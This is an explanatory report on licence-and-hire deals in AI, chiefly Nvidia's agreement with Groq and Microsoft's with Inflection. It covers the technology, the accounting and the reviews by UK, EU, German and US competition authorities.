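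The talks led to a partnership, and on 9 November 2026 Nvidia, Rebellions and the telecoms company SK Telecom signed a memorandum of understanding in Seoul. Rebellions plans to connect its next processor, the R200, to Nvidia's equipment through NVLink Fusion. NVLink is the fast connection that lets Nvidia's processors in one rack exchange data and share work. Yonhap's *Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI* (2026) explains that the Fusion programme allows other designers and large cloud companies to build their own processors into Nvidia's racks. Nvidia says that Rebellions will also use Nvidia's MGX design for the rack, and that SK Telecom plans to install the systems in its AI data centre. South Korea's science ministry supported the agreement and hopes it will bring Korean chips to more customers.

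As announced, the agreement does not license Rebellions' designs to Nvidia or transfer any staff, and Rebellions keeps its owners and the freedom to design what it likes. But customers who want the R200 in this form will also need Nvidia's connections and rack design, and Rebellions will depend on a competitor's technology for part of its product. The extent of that dependence is not yet settled, because a memorandum of understanding usually sets out intentions and leaves the binding terms for later.

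Nobody involved has publicly explained why the talks did not end in a purchase. Rebellions had wealthy shareholders, products on sale and a government with a stake in its success, whereas Poolside had run short of money and chips. A start-up in Rebellions' position can more easily refuse to part with its engineers. The Rebellions case also shows that Nvidia can bring a rival's chips into its own platform without hiring the people who design them.

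### Are the deals disguised takeovers?

The companies deny that they were acquired. Inflection's chief operating officer described it as "a wholly independent company" in which Microsoft had no investment. Poolside told its investors that its deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". These statements are accurate but incomplete. Inflection continued to exist as a company, and Poolside still has its founders, along with new capital and the right to sell the Model Factory to Nvidia's competitors.

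That right may be worth little without the staff. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office makes that argument about Groq in a press release (2026), and Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal say Nvidia acquired the company "in all but name". Hutchinson agrees, and calls non-exclusivity a helpful line to offer regulators. The companies' account would be more convincing if a major competitor of the buyer licensed the same technology and built a successful product with it.

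The number of people who moved is a better guide than the type of licence to whether a deal was a disguised takeover. Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's staff, and Nvidia made offers to nearly all of Poolside's technical staff. The term is fair for these deals because both buyers sought almost everything that made the start-ups valuable. It fits poorly for Amazon's deal with Covariant, which kept most of its employees, and Google's with Hume AI, which lost about eight people. Losing even a small group can be decisive if it includes the founders, but a company that keeps most of its team can at least try to replace them.

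Most of the companies kept some of their business, but few remained strong competitors. Inflection and Adept still exist, but neither now competes with the leading model developers. Character.AI kept its users and said it would rely more on models built by others. Windsurf's product survived under a new owner, and Scale AI's main loss was its customers. Groq, previously a chip designer with a cloud service, is now mainly a cloud company. It is too early to judge Poolside. Enfabrica has been silent since its deal, which suggests that little of it remains.

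Hutchinson expects investors to respond by changing their contracts. They could demand a veto over any deal that has the economic effect of a sale, or the right to start an auction when someone proposes one. They could also require that such deals count as a sale in determining who is paid first. Investors would then treat licence-and-hire deals as takeovers, even where merger law does not.

Siegel Singh worries about the longer-term effect on start-ups. Engineers accept the risk of joining one because they hope to share in the proceeds of a sale, and she argues that fewer will do so if buyers pay only the founders and a few selected employees. Venture funds might also invest less if they could no longer count on large payouts. There is some evidence for this among the model companies, since Adept's investors only broke even.

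In the chip deals, by contrast, Nvidia paid well over the amount invested in Enfabrica and more than twice the valuation of Groq. After the Groq deal, the analyst Karl Freund told Fortune (2026) that he expected d-Matrix, another designer of inference chips, to raise its next round at a much higher valuation. Such large payouts give investors a reason to back new chip designers, but they also give those designers a reason to sell their technology and staff to Nvidia instead of competing with it.

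## What did Nvidia obtain from Groq?

Nvidia obtained the right to use Groq's chip technology and most of the people who had developed it. Nvidia told investors in its *2026 Annual Report* that it had bought no customer contracts, existing products or shares. Groq kept those, along with its cloud service, GroqCloud. Eight months after the deal, Nvidia had a chip called the Groq 3 LPU in full production, and Groq was planning to install it.

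### The people and the price

The licence covers Groq's language processing unit (LPU), a chip designed for inference. Nvidia also licenses the names "Groq" and "LPU", and it uses the Groq name on its product although it does not own the company.

Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, is now Nvidia's chief software architect, according to Converge Digest's *Targets 200 MW Capacity by 2027* (2026). He had earlier led the development of Google's AI chip, the tensor processing unit. Groq's president, Sunny Madra, also moved to Nvidia. The finance chief, Simon Edwards, took over what remained of Groq, and Adam Winter had replaced him by June 2026.

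Reports differ on how many others left. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) put it at around 90% of Groq's employees. The South Korean journalist 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전*, reports 150 to 200 engineers. The two figures are consistent if Groq had roughly 170 to 220 employees, or if the second leaves out staff who were not engineers. Axios also published its figure four days after the announcement, when some employees may not yet have decided whether to leave.

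Axios and most other outlets reported a price of $20 billion, but Nvidia's accounts show $17 billion, of which it paid $13 billion at closing and owed $4 billion within a year. Two former Groq engineers, who still hold shares, described the other $3 billion in a lawsuit they filed in Delaware in October 2026. They put the licence fee at about $17 billion and say that executives and staff received about $3 billion more in restricted Nvidia shares, which employees earn in full only by staying. Companies normally record such shares as pay for future work, which would explain why Nvidia left them out of the purchase price.

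Axios' account of the payouts fits this. Staff who moved to Nvidia received cash for the Groq shares they had earned. In place of their unearned shares, they received Nvidia shares, which they earn over time, at a rate that valued Groq at $20 billion. About 50 people received everything in cash. Employees who stayed at Groq were also paid for their earned shares and received a stake in the continuing company, so they did somewhat better than the staff who stayed at Larch in the earlier example.

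The Larch example also left out tax. When a company's owners sell their shares, they owe tax on their gains, but the company usually owes nothing. Groq instead received a licence fee, which counts as its income. At the US federal corporate rate of 21%, the tax on $17 billion would be about $3.6 billion, before any deduction for past losses. Nvidia reported that it can deduct most of what it paid from its taxable income over time.

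The two engineers say the deal cost ordinary shareholders billions of dollars, partly through this tax bill. They are suing Groq's directors and a former officer, alleging that the board held no shareholder vote and did not seek the best price (Law360, *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*). Groq calls the suit baseless and says the deal brought considerable value to investors and employees. Nvidia paid at least $17 billion, and investors had valued Groq at $6.9 billion three months earlier, so the plaintiffs will have to show that a better offer was realistic.

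### What the accounts reveal

Nvidia assigned $2.5 billion of the price to Groq's existing technology. It recorded the other $14.4 billion, about 85%, as goodwill, which is the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the assets a buyer can identify separately. Nvidia attributed this goodwill mainly to the workforce and to future development of the licensed technology.

The $2.5 billion is an estimate of what it would cost to recreate the technology, so by its own figures Nvidia paid nearly seven times that cost. It may have been paying to save several years, or for engineers it could not have hired one by one. It may also have been paying to avoid competing with Groq, but accounting rules have no separate line for that, so any such premium would also be recorded as goodwill.

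The goodwill also shows that Nvidia accounted for the deal as the acquisition of a business, even though its legal form was a licence and a set of job offers. Under US accounting rules, a company records goodwill when it acquires a business, but not when it acquires only a group of assets. This accounting treatment makes it harder for Nvidia to argue, in the Justice Department's current inquiry or in court, that the licence and the hiring were unrelated. It does not mean that Nvidia should have made an HSR filing, because the HSR Act has its own definitions.

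### How an LPU works

Memory speed limits how fast a model can generate an answer. A GPU keeps the model's weights in HBM, while an LPU keeps them in SRAM on the chip itself, so the data travels a much shorter distance. Each of the 72 Nvidia GPUs in Epoch AI's earlier example can read about 8 terabytes a second from its HBM, compared with 150 terabytes a second for a Groq 3 LPU reading from its SRAM.

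SRAM's drawback is its low capacity. It typically uses six transistors to store one bit, so the 500 megabytes on a Groq 3 LPU take up about 24 billion transistors. A current data-centre GPU has hundreds of gigabytes of HBM. The 500 gigabytes of weights in Kimi K2.6, the model in Epoch's example, would fill 1,000 LPUs.

Groq therefore linked many chips and spread one model across them. If the 1,000 LPUs are divided into 60 groups, each holding one layer of the model, a token has to pass through all 60 groups in turn. Each chip can read its entire memory in 3.3 microseconds (500 megabytes ÷ 150 terabytes a second), so the 60 reads take 0.2 milliseconds in total. The rack of GPUs needed about 0.9 milliseconds to read the same weights.

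This works only if no chip has to wait for another. In most processors, the hardware schedules tasks and data fetches while a program is running, so the time each step takes can vary. With 1,000 chips in a chain, small delays would add up. Groq moved these decisions to the compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip. Before the model runs, the compiler schedules what each part of each chip will do at each moment and when data will pass between chips. Every chip can then send its results on schedule without checking whether the next one is ready.

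An LPU system serves each user very quickly, but it needs a lot of hardware to hold a large model. It is also less flexible than a GPU because the compiler has to prepare a new schedule for each model. Groq's chips were never a general replacement for Nvidia's and were of little use for training large models, which takes far more memory.

Nvidia sells the Groq 3 LPU in racks of 256, under the name Groq 3 LPX.

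| Groq 3 | One LPU | Rack of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at 8-bit precision | 1.2 petaflops | About 307 petaflops |
| SRAM | 500 megabytes | 128 gigabytes |
| Speed of reading SRAM | 150 terabytes a second | About 38,000 terabytes a second |
| Links between chips | 2.5 terabytes a second | 640 terabytes a second |

A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. Each rack also has 12 terabytes of ordinary memory, which is larger but much slower than the SRAM. By these figures, Kimi K2.6 would fill the SRAM of almost four racks.

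Samsung makes the LPU on a 4-nanometre process, and the chip does not use HBM. Nvidia can therefore make more LPUs without using up its share of HBM or of TSMC's capacity, both of which its main GPUs need. This is a considerable advantage while both are scarce. The LPU also avoids two of the chokepoints through which governments can influence GPU supply.

### Sharing the work with GPUs

Nvidia sells the LPU to complement its GPUs, not replace them. An LPX rack works alongside a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, Nvidia's newest generation, and each type of chip does the part of inference that suits its memory.

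The GPUs first process the user's input, which produces a large working record that the model consults for every token it generates. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* describes the LPUs as then taking over to generate the answer, but Nvidia describes the GPUs and LPUs as jointly computing every layer of the model for every token. In each layer, the GPUs handle attention, the step that consults the working record, which is too large for SRAM. The LPUs handle the feed-forward step, which uses only the model's fixed weights and benefits most from fast memory reads.

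This arrangement deals with the LPU's main weakness. Groq on its own had to fit both the weights and each user's working record into its linked chips. When GPUs hold the record, the LPUs can use nearly all their SRAM for weights.

The best published evidence of the system's speed is a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, produced 3,400 tokens a second on the LPX with an input of 100,000 tokens, which Nvidia says is four times as fast as the nearest alternative. StorageReview points out that the comparison was uneven, because Nvidia's result came from a private system before release and the others came from public services with live customers. The model is also small. At one byte per weight, its 31 billion weights would fill about a quarter of a single rack's SRAM, whereas Nvidia advertises the LPX mainly for models with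 a trillion weights or more. The test shows that the chip is very fast, but not how well the system will run the largest models for paying customers.

Nvidia announced the LPX on 16 March 2026. Nvidia (2026) said on 24 August that the LPX was in full production and that Nebius, a cloud company, would be the first to adopt it. Nebius was due to install the racks later that year, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA (NVDA)’s $20 Billion Groq Bet Goes Live This Year*. Nvidia has denied a report that it would ship LPUs to China by the end of 2026.

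### Groq before the deal

In September 2025 Groq raised $750 million at a valuation of $6.9 billion, up from $2.8 billion in August 2024 (Çıtak, 2025, *AI chip startup Groq raises $750 million at a $6.9 billion valuation*). Axios puts its total funding since 2016 at around $3.3 billion. Groq sold access to its LPUs through its own cloud and installed them on customers' premises, where they ran open models from companies such as Meta, Google and OpenAI. Groq said more than two million developers used its service.

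Groq's revenue is harder to judge, because it was a private company that did not publish accounts. A developer who tries the service for free counts towards the two million as much as one who spends heavily, so that total is a poor guide to revenue. Nvidia did not publish combined results for the two companies because it considered the effect too small to matter. This is only weak evidence that Groq's revenue was small, since Nvidia made a profit of $120 billion that year and even several hundred million dollars would have made little difference.

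### Groq after the deal

Groq needed new money within months, since most of the licence fee went to its shareholders. Groq (2026) announced in June that it had raised $650 million to expand its cloud. The Next Web's *Nvidia paid Groq $20 billion and took its top engineers* reported that Groq had asked the investors it had just paid out to reinvest some of the money. Two of them, Disruptive and Infinitum, promised to make up any shortfall.

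In August Groq (2026) announced another $350 million in funding at a $3.5 billion valuation, with "planned participation from NVIDIA". Dina (2026), in *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation*, describes Nvidia as having joined the round. But SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding* (2026) reports that Nvidia planned to join later and that Groq did not say how much it would invest. As of August, Groq expected Nvidia to become a part-owner, but the stake could be small.

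| | September 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $6.9 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Main business | Designing LPUs and selling their use | Running a cloud for AI |
| Hardware | Its own LPUs | Its own LPUs and Nvidia's systems |
| Developers using the service | Over 2 million | Over 6 million |
| Relationship with Nvidia | Competitor | Licensor, customer and partner |

The valuation has halved, but the two figures are for different businesses. The earlier one included the chip designers and the prospect of selling their future chips, for which shareholders have since received most of $17 billion, less tax. Groq LLC, the company that made the August announcement, described the round as its Series A, a term for a start-up's first large investment. Particle.news' *Groq Lines Up $650 Million to Build Groq2 Neocloud Business* describes a successor company that kept the cloud business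 and the intellectual property. Groq says the lower figure reflects its new position and is not a fall in value, according to *Groq获3.5亿美元融资转型AI云服务 估值35亿* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 中财网.

The $3.5 billion valuation may still overstate Groq's value. It includes the new investment, so if Groq had not yet spent any of the $1 billion it raised in 2026, investors valued the rest of the business at about $2.5 billion. Disruptive, whose founder Alex Davis is Groq's executive chairman, also led both rounds, and an outside investor might have set a different price.

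Groq now runs 13 data centres in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia-Pacific. It expects to expand its capacity from 54 megawatts to more than 200 in 2027. It plans to install Nvidia's LPX racks and rent out clusters of Nvidia hardware for both training and inference. Groq claims to have the only engineers with experience of running LPUs at scale, which may be an advantage for a cloud company. But it would buy new LPUs from Nvidia, and it has not announced any plan to design a successor chip.

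### A rival removed, or a chip brought to market?

Senators Warren and Blumenthal think the deal removed a competitor. In a letter to Jensen Huang published by Senator Warren's office (2026), they argue that Nvidia faced the most competition in the inference part of the AI chip market, where Groq was an emerging threat. They cite a Reuters report that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips for some inference work, but the talks were "shut down" after the deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy three gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia.

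The OpenAI episode is the senators' best evidence because a real customer lost an alternative, but it does not show that Groq would have won much of OpenAI's business. Even in August 2026, Groq's whole network had a capacity of 54 megawatts, and OpenAI's order from Nvidia was more than 55 times as large. Groq would have needed far more money, manufacturing capacity and electricity to serve a customer of that size. It also had no GPUs of its own to make up for the LPU's small memory.

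On the more favourable reading, Nvidia supplied the customers, money and GPU that Groq needed to go with its LPU, and the combined system was in full production within eight months. Cloud companies that would have hesitated to depend on a start-up can now order LPUs from the supplier they already use.

The timing suggests that Groq's design was not in trouble. Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPU 82 days after the deal, and an advanced chip takes years to design, so Groq's engineers must have done most of the work before they joined Nvidia. Groq lacked scale, but it was not failing, since it had just raised $750 million and had a competitive new chip nearly ready.

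Nvidia did not need to hire Groq's engineers just to connect its chips to Groq's. Its agreement with Rebellions provides for Rebellions' inference chips to work inside Nvidia's racks, while Rebellions keeps its staff and designs. Groq could perhaps have made a similar arrangement. The LPX is more closely integrated, with both kinds of chip working on every layer for every token, and the engineers may have had to work as one team to achieve that so quickly. Even so, a partnership would have left a second company developing new LPUs. Now a customer that wants the newest LPU has to buy it from Nvidia or rent it from a cloud company that has done so.

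## How have competition authorities responded?

Authorities in Europe and the United States have investigated at least four licence-and-hire deals, but none has blocked or reversed one. The UK, German and EU authorities all concluded that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger in substance. The US agencies have looked into more deals, including Nvidia's with Groq, without publishing a conclusion on any of them.

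| Authority | Deal | Was it a merger? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA (UK) | Microsoft, Inflection | Yes | Cleared, September 2024 |
| European Commission | Microsoft, Inflection | Yes | Case ended without a decision, September 2024 |
| Bundeskartellamt (Germany) | Microsoft, Inflection | Yes | Closed for lack of jurisdiction, November 2024 |
| FTC (US) | Microsoft, Inflection | No published finding | Press reported the inquiry in June 2024 |
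| FTC (US) | Amazon, Adept | No published finding | Press reported an informal inquiry in July 2024 |
| Justice Department (US) | Google, Character.AI | No published finding | Press reported the inquiry in May 2025 |
| Justice Department (US) | Nvidia, Groq | No published finding | Press reported the inquiry in September 2026 |

### The UK: a merger, but a harmless one

The CMA asked Microsoft for information on 22 March 2024, three days after the Inflection deal became public, and decided the case on 4 September. Its *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) is the fullest official analysis of a licence-and-hire deal so far.

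Besides the licence and the job offers, Microsoft paid for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring, enlarged its existing line of credit to the company, and lent some of its new employees back to Inflection for technical support. It also gained access to computing clusters, so the deal moved compute as well as people, though the CMA's published text omits how much compute.

Microsoft argued that it had only hired people and bought inputs, as any company may do. Each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer. No offer depended on anyone else accepting, and some people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. Microsoft said it needed the licence only so that its new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Inflection still owned its products and could license them to anyone. Microsoft also said it never wanted to buy the whole company, because it already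 had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not need Inflection's chatbot, users or trademark.

To decide whether Microsoft had acquired a business, the CMA used a test from a 2015 Supreme Court judgment about the ferries of SeaFrance, a bankrupt cross-Channel operator. A buyer acquires a business if it gets more than it could have obtained by buying the same assets separately on the open market, and if the extra value comes from their earlier use together. Microsoft got more than it would have by recruiting AI engineers one at a time, because the team already had established projects and ways of working. The team could start on Copilot at once and continue the consumer products it had been developing.

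The CMA also reasoned that AI technology soon goes out of date unless a skilled team keeps working on it, which made the team the core of the business. It concluded that the team and its know-how would have been enough to make the deal a merger, even without the licence or the computing clusters.

The separate job offers did not change the CMA's view, because all of them depended on Inflection first agreeing not to sue, and almost the whole team moved. It also did not matter to the CMA that the employees had signed new contracts instead of transferring under their old ones.

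Inflection's UK turnover was too low to give the CMA jurisdiction, so the CMA relied on the companies' combined share of supply, which must reach 25% after the deal. It counted visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 and included ChatGPT in Microsoft's share, because it believed Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. The combined share was 60–70%, of which Inflection contributed at most 5 percentage points. A buyer that already has more than a quarter of a market can therefore meet this test by taking over a very small competitor.

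The same small share then helped to clear the deal. The CMA could refer it for an in-depth inquiry only if there was a realistic prospect that it would substantially lessen competition, and the CMA found none. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was about as capable as many rivals but had failed to build or keep a large audience. Its distinctive feature was emotional intelligence, which competitors could copy if users came to value it. Inflection had only begun to sell models to businesses, and none of the potential customers who spoke to the CMA saw any feature that made them more attractive than established alternatives.

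The CMA had six months for the case instead of its usual four, partly because the companies agreed to an extension and partly because they were late in providing information it had demanded, which paused its deadline for over a month.

### The EU: a case that ended before it began

The European Commission agreed that the deal was a merger but never judged its effects. The deal fell below the EU's turnover thresholds, and the companies had not notified it in any member state. But Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states ask the Commission to examine a deal below those thresholds. In July 2024 the Commission invited them to do so, and seven did.

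The European Commission (2024) reasoned that Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots. It also relied on Inflection's announcement that it would switch to developing AI for companies. The Commission concluded that these facts together amounted to a structural change in the market, and therefore to a concentration.

On 3 September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, which develops cancer tests. It held that a member state cannot refer a merger to the Commission if its own law gives it no power to review that merger. According to Foo Yun Chee of Reuters, the judges also said that the Commission may not encourage national authorities to make such requests. All seven states withdrew their requests, and on 18 September, a day before its deadline, the Commission announced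 that it would take no decision.

The Dutch competition authority, ACM, was one of those that withdrew. ACM explains in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* that it had feared the loss of an innovative new competitor whose user base had grown quickly. When it withdrew, it repeated its long-standing request for the power to call in smaller deals. The CMA's finding that Pi had not sustained its growth is better evidence, because the CMA had internal documents from both companies and had questioned their competitors, while ACM had only asked for an investigation. ACM's chairman, Martijn Snoep, accepted that it remained to be seen whether the deal would do harm.

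### Germany: the right kind of deal, too few users

With no EU decision coming, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had to decide whether to conduct its own review of the deal. It examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders, and concluded that hiring nearly all the staff and obtaining rights to the main intellectual property amounted to a de facto takeover. According to a commentary from the University of Würzburg, the authority had until recently not thought merger control could cover such cases.

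The price also exceeded the €400 million threshold in Germany's deal-value test, but Pi had too few German users for Inflection to count as having substantial operations there. The Bundeskartellamt closed the case. Its president, Andreas Mundt, nevertheless said in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) that the test lets the authority review such deals and, if necessary, prohibit them.

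The authority also had to work out how much turnover to attribute to a group of employees and a licence. According to Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024), the authority presumably counted all of Inflection's turnover, because it found that the employees and agreements made up the company's entire competitive potential. If so, a buyer that takes nearly the whole team cannot argue that it acquired no turnover because the customers stayed behind.

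### Can a licence and a set of hires be a merger?

All three authorities that ruled on the Inflection deal assessed the arrangement as a whole, and the CMA also found that the hiring alone could have been enough to bring it under merger review. These rulings contradict the common claim among commentators that authorities cannot act on such deals. The Next Web, for example, argues that European rules do not obviously cover them because neither a licence nor a recruitment drive is a concentration on its own.

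These deals can therefore count as mergers under European law, but authorities lack the power to review some of them. The Illumina judgment still leaves an EU route open. A member state that can review a deal under its own law may refer it to the Commission, and Germany has now stated that its law can cover this type of deal. If Inflection had had many more German users, Germany could have reviewed the deal or asked the Commission to do so.

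The rulings are less secure than their agreement suggests, however. Only the CMA issued a full decision, and at that stage it needed only to believe that a merger "may be the case". The Commission and the Bundeskartellamt gave their views when they closed their cases. In all three cases Microsoft could keep what it had obtained, so it had no reason to appeal, and no court has ruled on the reasoning. Inflection was an extreme case because almost everyone left, so the authorities did not have to say whether hiring a quarter of the staff, as Amazon did at Covariant, would be enough to count as a merger.

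The CMA has also found that some AI partnerships fall outside merger review. Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships* (2024) compares the Inflection decision with the CMA's ruling on Microsoft and the French AI developer Mistral, where the CMA found no merger because the agreements did not make Mistral dependent enough for Microsoft to influence its policy. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) records its March 2025 decision that Microsoft's much larger partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for investigation either. Unlike Inflection, Mistral and OpenAI kept their teams, and Linklaters notes that the CMA placed considerable weight on the Inflection team's move.

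By the same reasoning, Nvidia's deal with Groq looks like a merger. Most of the staff appear to have moved, Groq changed from designing chips to running a cloud service, and Nvidia launched the next LPU within three months. Nvidia's accounts record about 85% of the price as goodwill, which measures the extra value that the CMA looked for.

Jurisdiction is less certain. Nvidia's share of AI chips is so large that almost any UK sales by Groq might have satisfied the share of supply test, but the CMA's usual four-month deadline would have passed in late April 2026. The price was far above Germany's €400 million threshold, but Groq has not published how many German customers it had.

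### Inquiries and warnings in the United States

In 2021, before the AI deals, then FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra warned that technology companies might be structuring deals to avoid notification, according to WilmerHale. In June 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured its Inflection deal this way. The FTC opened an informal inquiry into Amazon's deal with Adept in July, after three senators had complained about it. In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining Google's deal with Character.AI. None of these inquiries has led to a public finding.

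In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, warning that they could lock in the dominance of large technology companies. The report is not a ruling, and it covers deals in which a cloud company invests in a developer that keeps its own team, rather than licence-and-hire deals. It is more relevant to Meta's purchase of a stake in Scale AI than to Nvidia's deal with Groq.

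FTC officials addressed licence-and-hire deals directly a year later. Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador warned companies against "creative deal structures" and said the agency could examine a talent deal even if the companies had not filed for merger review. The next day, 16 January 2026, chairman Andrew Ferguson said the FTC was beginning to examine acquihires to make sure companies were not using them to avoid merger review. Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) described this as a sign that the issue mattered to the Trump administration.

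On 25 March the FTC and the Justice Department requested public comment on the HSR filing form and asked about acquihires. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FTC and DOJ Launch Joint Public Inquiry Into HSR Act Premerger Notification* (2026) quotes their concern about a growing number of unreported deals with "the practical effect of eliminating a market participant".

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, disagreed that the rules should change. Its *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) called the concerns about acquihires speculative. A more practical difficulty is defining which deals a new rule would cover. Davis Polk's *Antitrust agencies request public comment* (2026) warns that a loosely worded rule on non-exclusive licences could require filings for many ordinary business agreements.

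Ferguson gave his most detailed account in June, in an interview with the regulatory news service MLex (2026). He said the FTC had become better at discovering these deals before they closed, when staff can still ask whether an arrangement resembles a merger. Early discovery matters because the companies believe they have no duty to file and because a finished deal is hard to undo. The FTC was studying whether its existing tools were enough. Ferguson said acquihires used to involve a handful of engineers, and that the billion-dollar versions filled him with "some alarm".

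Ferguson also told companies that they no longer needed licence-and-hire structures, because the FTC would not delay a lawful deal. This assurance assumes that companies use the structure mainly to escape a slow or hostile regulator. Google's deal with Contextual AI in May suggests that they have other reasons too, because it was small enough that an ordinary purchase would not have needed a filing. Neither Ferguson's alarm nor his assurance ended the practice, as Nvidia agreed its $6 billion deal with Poolside two months after the interview.

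Ferguson was less worried about "killer acquisitions", in which a dominant company buys a smaller one to shut it down. He thought language-model developers competed so intensely that a buyer was more likely to want the technology for its own products. He would act if he saw documents showing that a buyer meant to eliminate a threat. His argument is weaker for chips, where Nvidia faces far less competition than any model developer. Nvidia did put Groq's technology into a product, but a dominant company can use a rival's technology and remove the rival in the same deal.

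### The senators' letters

In a letter of 4 February 2026, published by Warren's office (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden pressed the FTC and the Justice Department to go further. They called the deals of Meta, Google and Nvidia de facto mergers and asked the agencies to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law. Their main evidence of harm was Scale AI, which cut 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors within weeks of Meta's investment. The cuts show harm to Scale AI and its workers but not necessarily to competition, because Scale's customers could switch to other suppliers.

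Senators Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 19 March. They asked why Nvidia had licensed Groq's technology instead of buying the company, and whether it had done so to avoid antitrust scrutiny. They also asked what share of Groq's staff Nvidia would hire, who would own the LPU designs and whether other companies could still license them. They gave Huang until 3 April to reply, though individual senators cannot compel an answer.

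Besides the lost talks between Groq and OpenAI, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) discuss the future of Groq's partnership with the US Department of Energy, announced six days before the deal. They also argue that losing a competitor will make the United States less able to compete with China, which is promoting open standards among its own chipmakers. Their strongest argument is that a licence to Groq's design is worth less to other companies now that Groq's engineers work for Nvidia.

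The senators overstate the purchase when they repeat a press report that Nvidia would receive "all of Groq's assets". Nvidia did not take Groq's customer contracts, existing products or cloud service.

### The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia and Groq

On 9 September 2026 the New York Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny (Reuters, *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports*, 2026). The department had reportedly opened the inquiry shortly after the deal was announced in December and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. It could fine Nvidia if it found wrongdoing but was unlikely to try to reverse the deal. The department has not announced an outcome.

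A spokesperson for Nvidia called Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed" and cited benefits to innovation, entrepreneurs and consumers. The Next Web observes that the spokesperson defended the result of the deal but did not explain why Nvidia chose its structure, which is what the department wants to know.

The Next Web also thinks that Nvidia's later deal with Poolside could count against it, because a repeated pattern is harder to present as separate commercial decisions. The pattern began before Groq, with Enfabrica. But repetition does not prove that Nvidia meant to avoid merger review, since a company that preferred licences for speed, or to avoid a start-up's debts, would also use them repeatedly. Nvidia's internal documents would be better evidence. The CMA learned most about Microsoft's aims from Microsoft's board papers, and an authority can obtain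 similar material from Nvidia through a formal request.

### Why the Justice Department is unlikely to reverse the deal

The department could fine Nvidia more easily than it could reverse the deal, partly because it is investigating whether Nvidia avoided notification. The US agencies are concerned both that companies use these deals to avoid notification and that the deals weaken young competitors. To fine Nvidia for failing to file, the government would have to show that the deal was in substance a reportable acquisition, but not that it harmed anyone. To reverse the deal, it would normally have to prove under Section 7 of the Clayton Act that the deal may substantially lessen competition. Groq's small size would make that harder to prove, just as Inflection's weak position led the CMA to clear Microsoft's deal with it.

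Groq was nevertheless a stronger competitor than Inflection, which was struggling to find users. Groq had just raised $750 million and had a new chip nearly ready. Nvidia is also more dominant in AI chips than Microsoft was in chatbots, not counting ChatGPT. An authority that reviewed the Groq deal on its merits would therefore have had more to investigate, so the clearance of Microsoft's deal is a poor guide to what it would have decided.

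No authority has yet carried out a merger review of a licence-and-hire deal before it closed. The CMA came closest to a full review, but by the time it decided, Inflection's former staff had been working for Microsoft for months. If it had found serious harm, it would have had to look for a way to restore a company whose team had left. Merger-review thresholds add to the problem because most measure a start-up's sales or users.

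The Justice Department faces the same difficulty with Groq, and the difficulty has grown during the inquiry. Nvidia's LPU racks are now in full production, and Groq plans to install them in its own cloud. Cancelling the licence would not return the engineers to Groq and might take a working product away from customers without creating a second supplier.

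## Have the deals made the supply of inference chips more concentrated?

The deals have hardly changed the concentration of chip supply, measured by current sales. Nvidia was selling about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power before it licensed Groq's design, and Groq supplied well under 1%. The case against the Groq deal therefore rests on the share Groq might have won later. It also concerns only chip design, because none of the deals involved a factory or a memory maker.

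### Shares of computing power by designer

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how much computing power each large chip designer sells per quarter. It converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit calculations each chip can do per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A seventh-generation Google TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s.

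The first two columns below are calculated from Epoch AI's January 2026 data. The last column comes from Voronoi's *Ranked*, which uses the same measure.

| Designer | Q4 2024 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 65.1% | 61.0% | 65.5% |
| Google | 14.9% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| AMD | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 6.9% | 10.0% | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 2.4% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Total sold, in H100-equivalents | 1.9 million | 3.9 million | 4.5 million |

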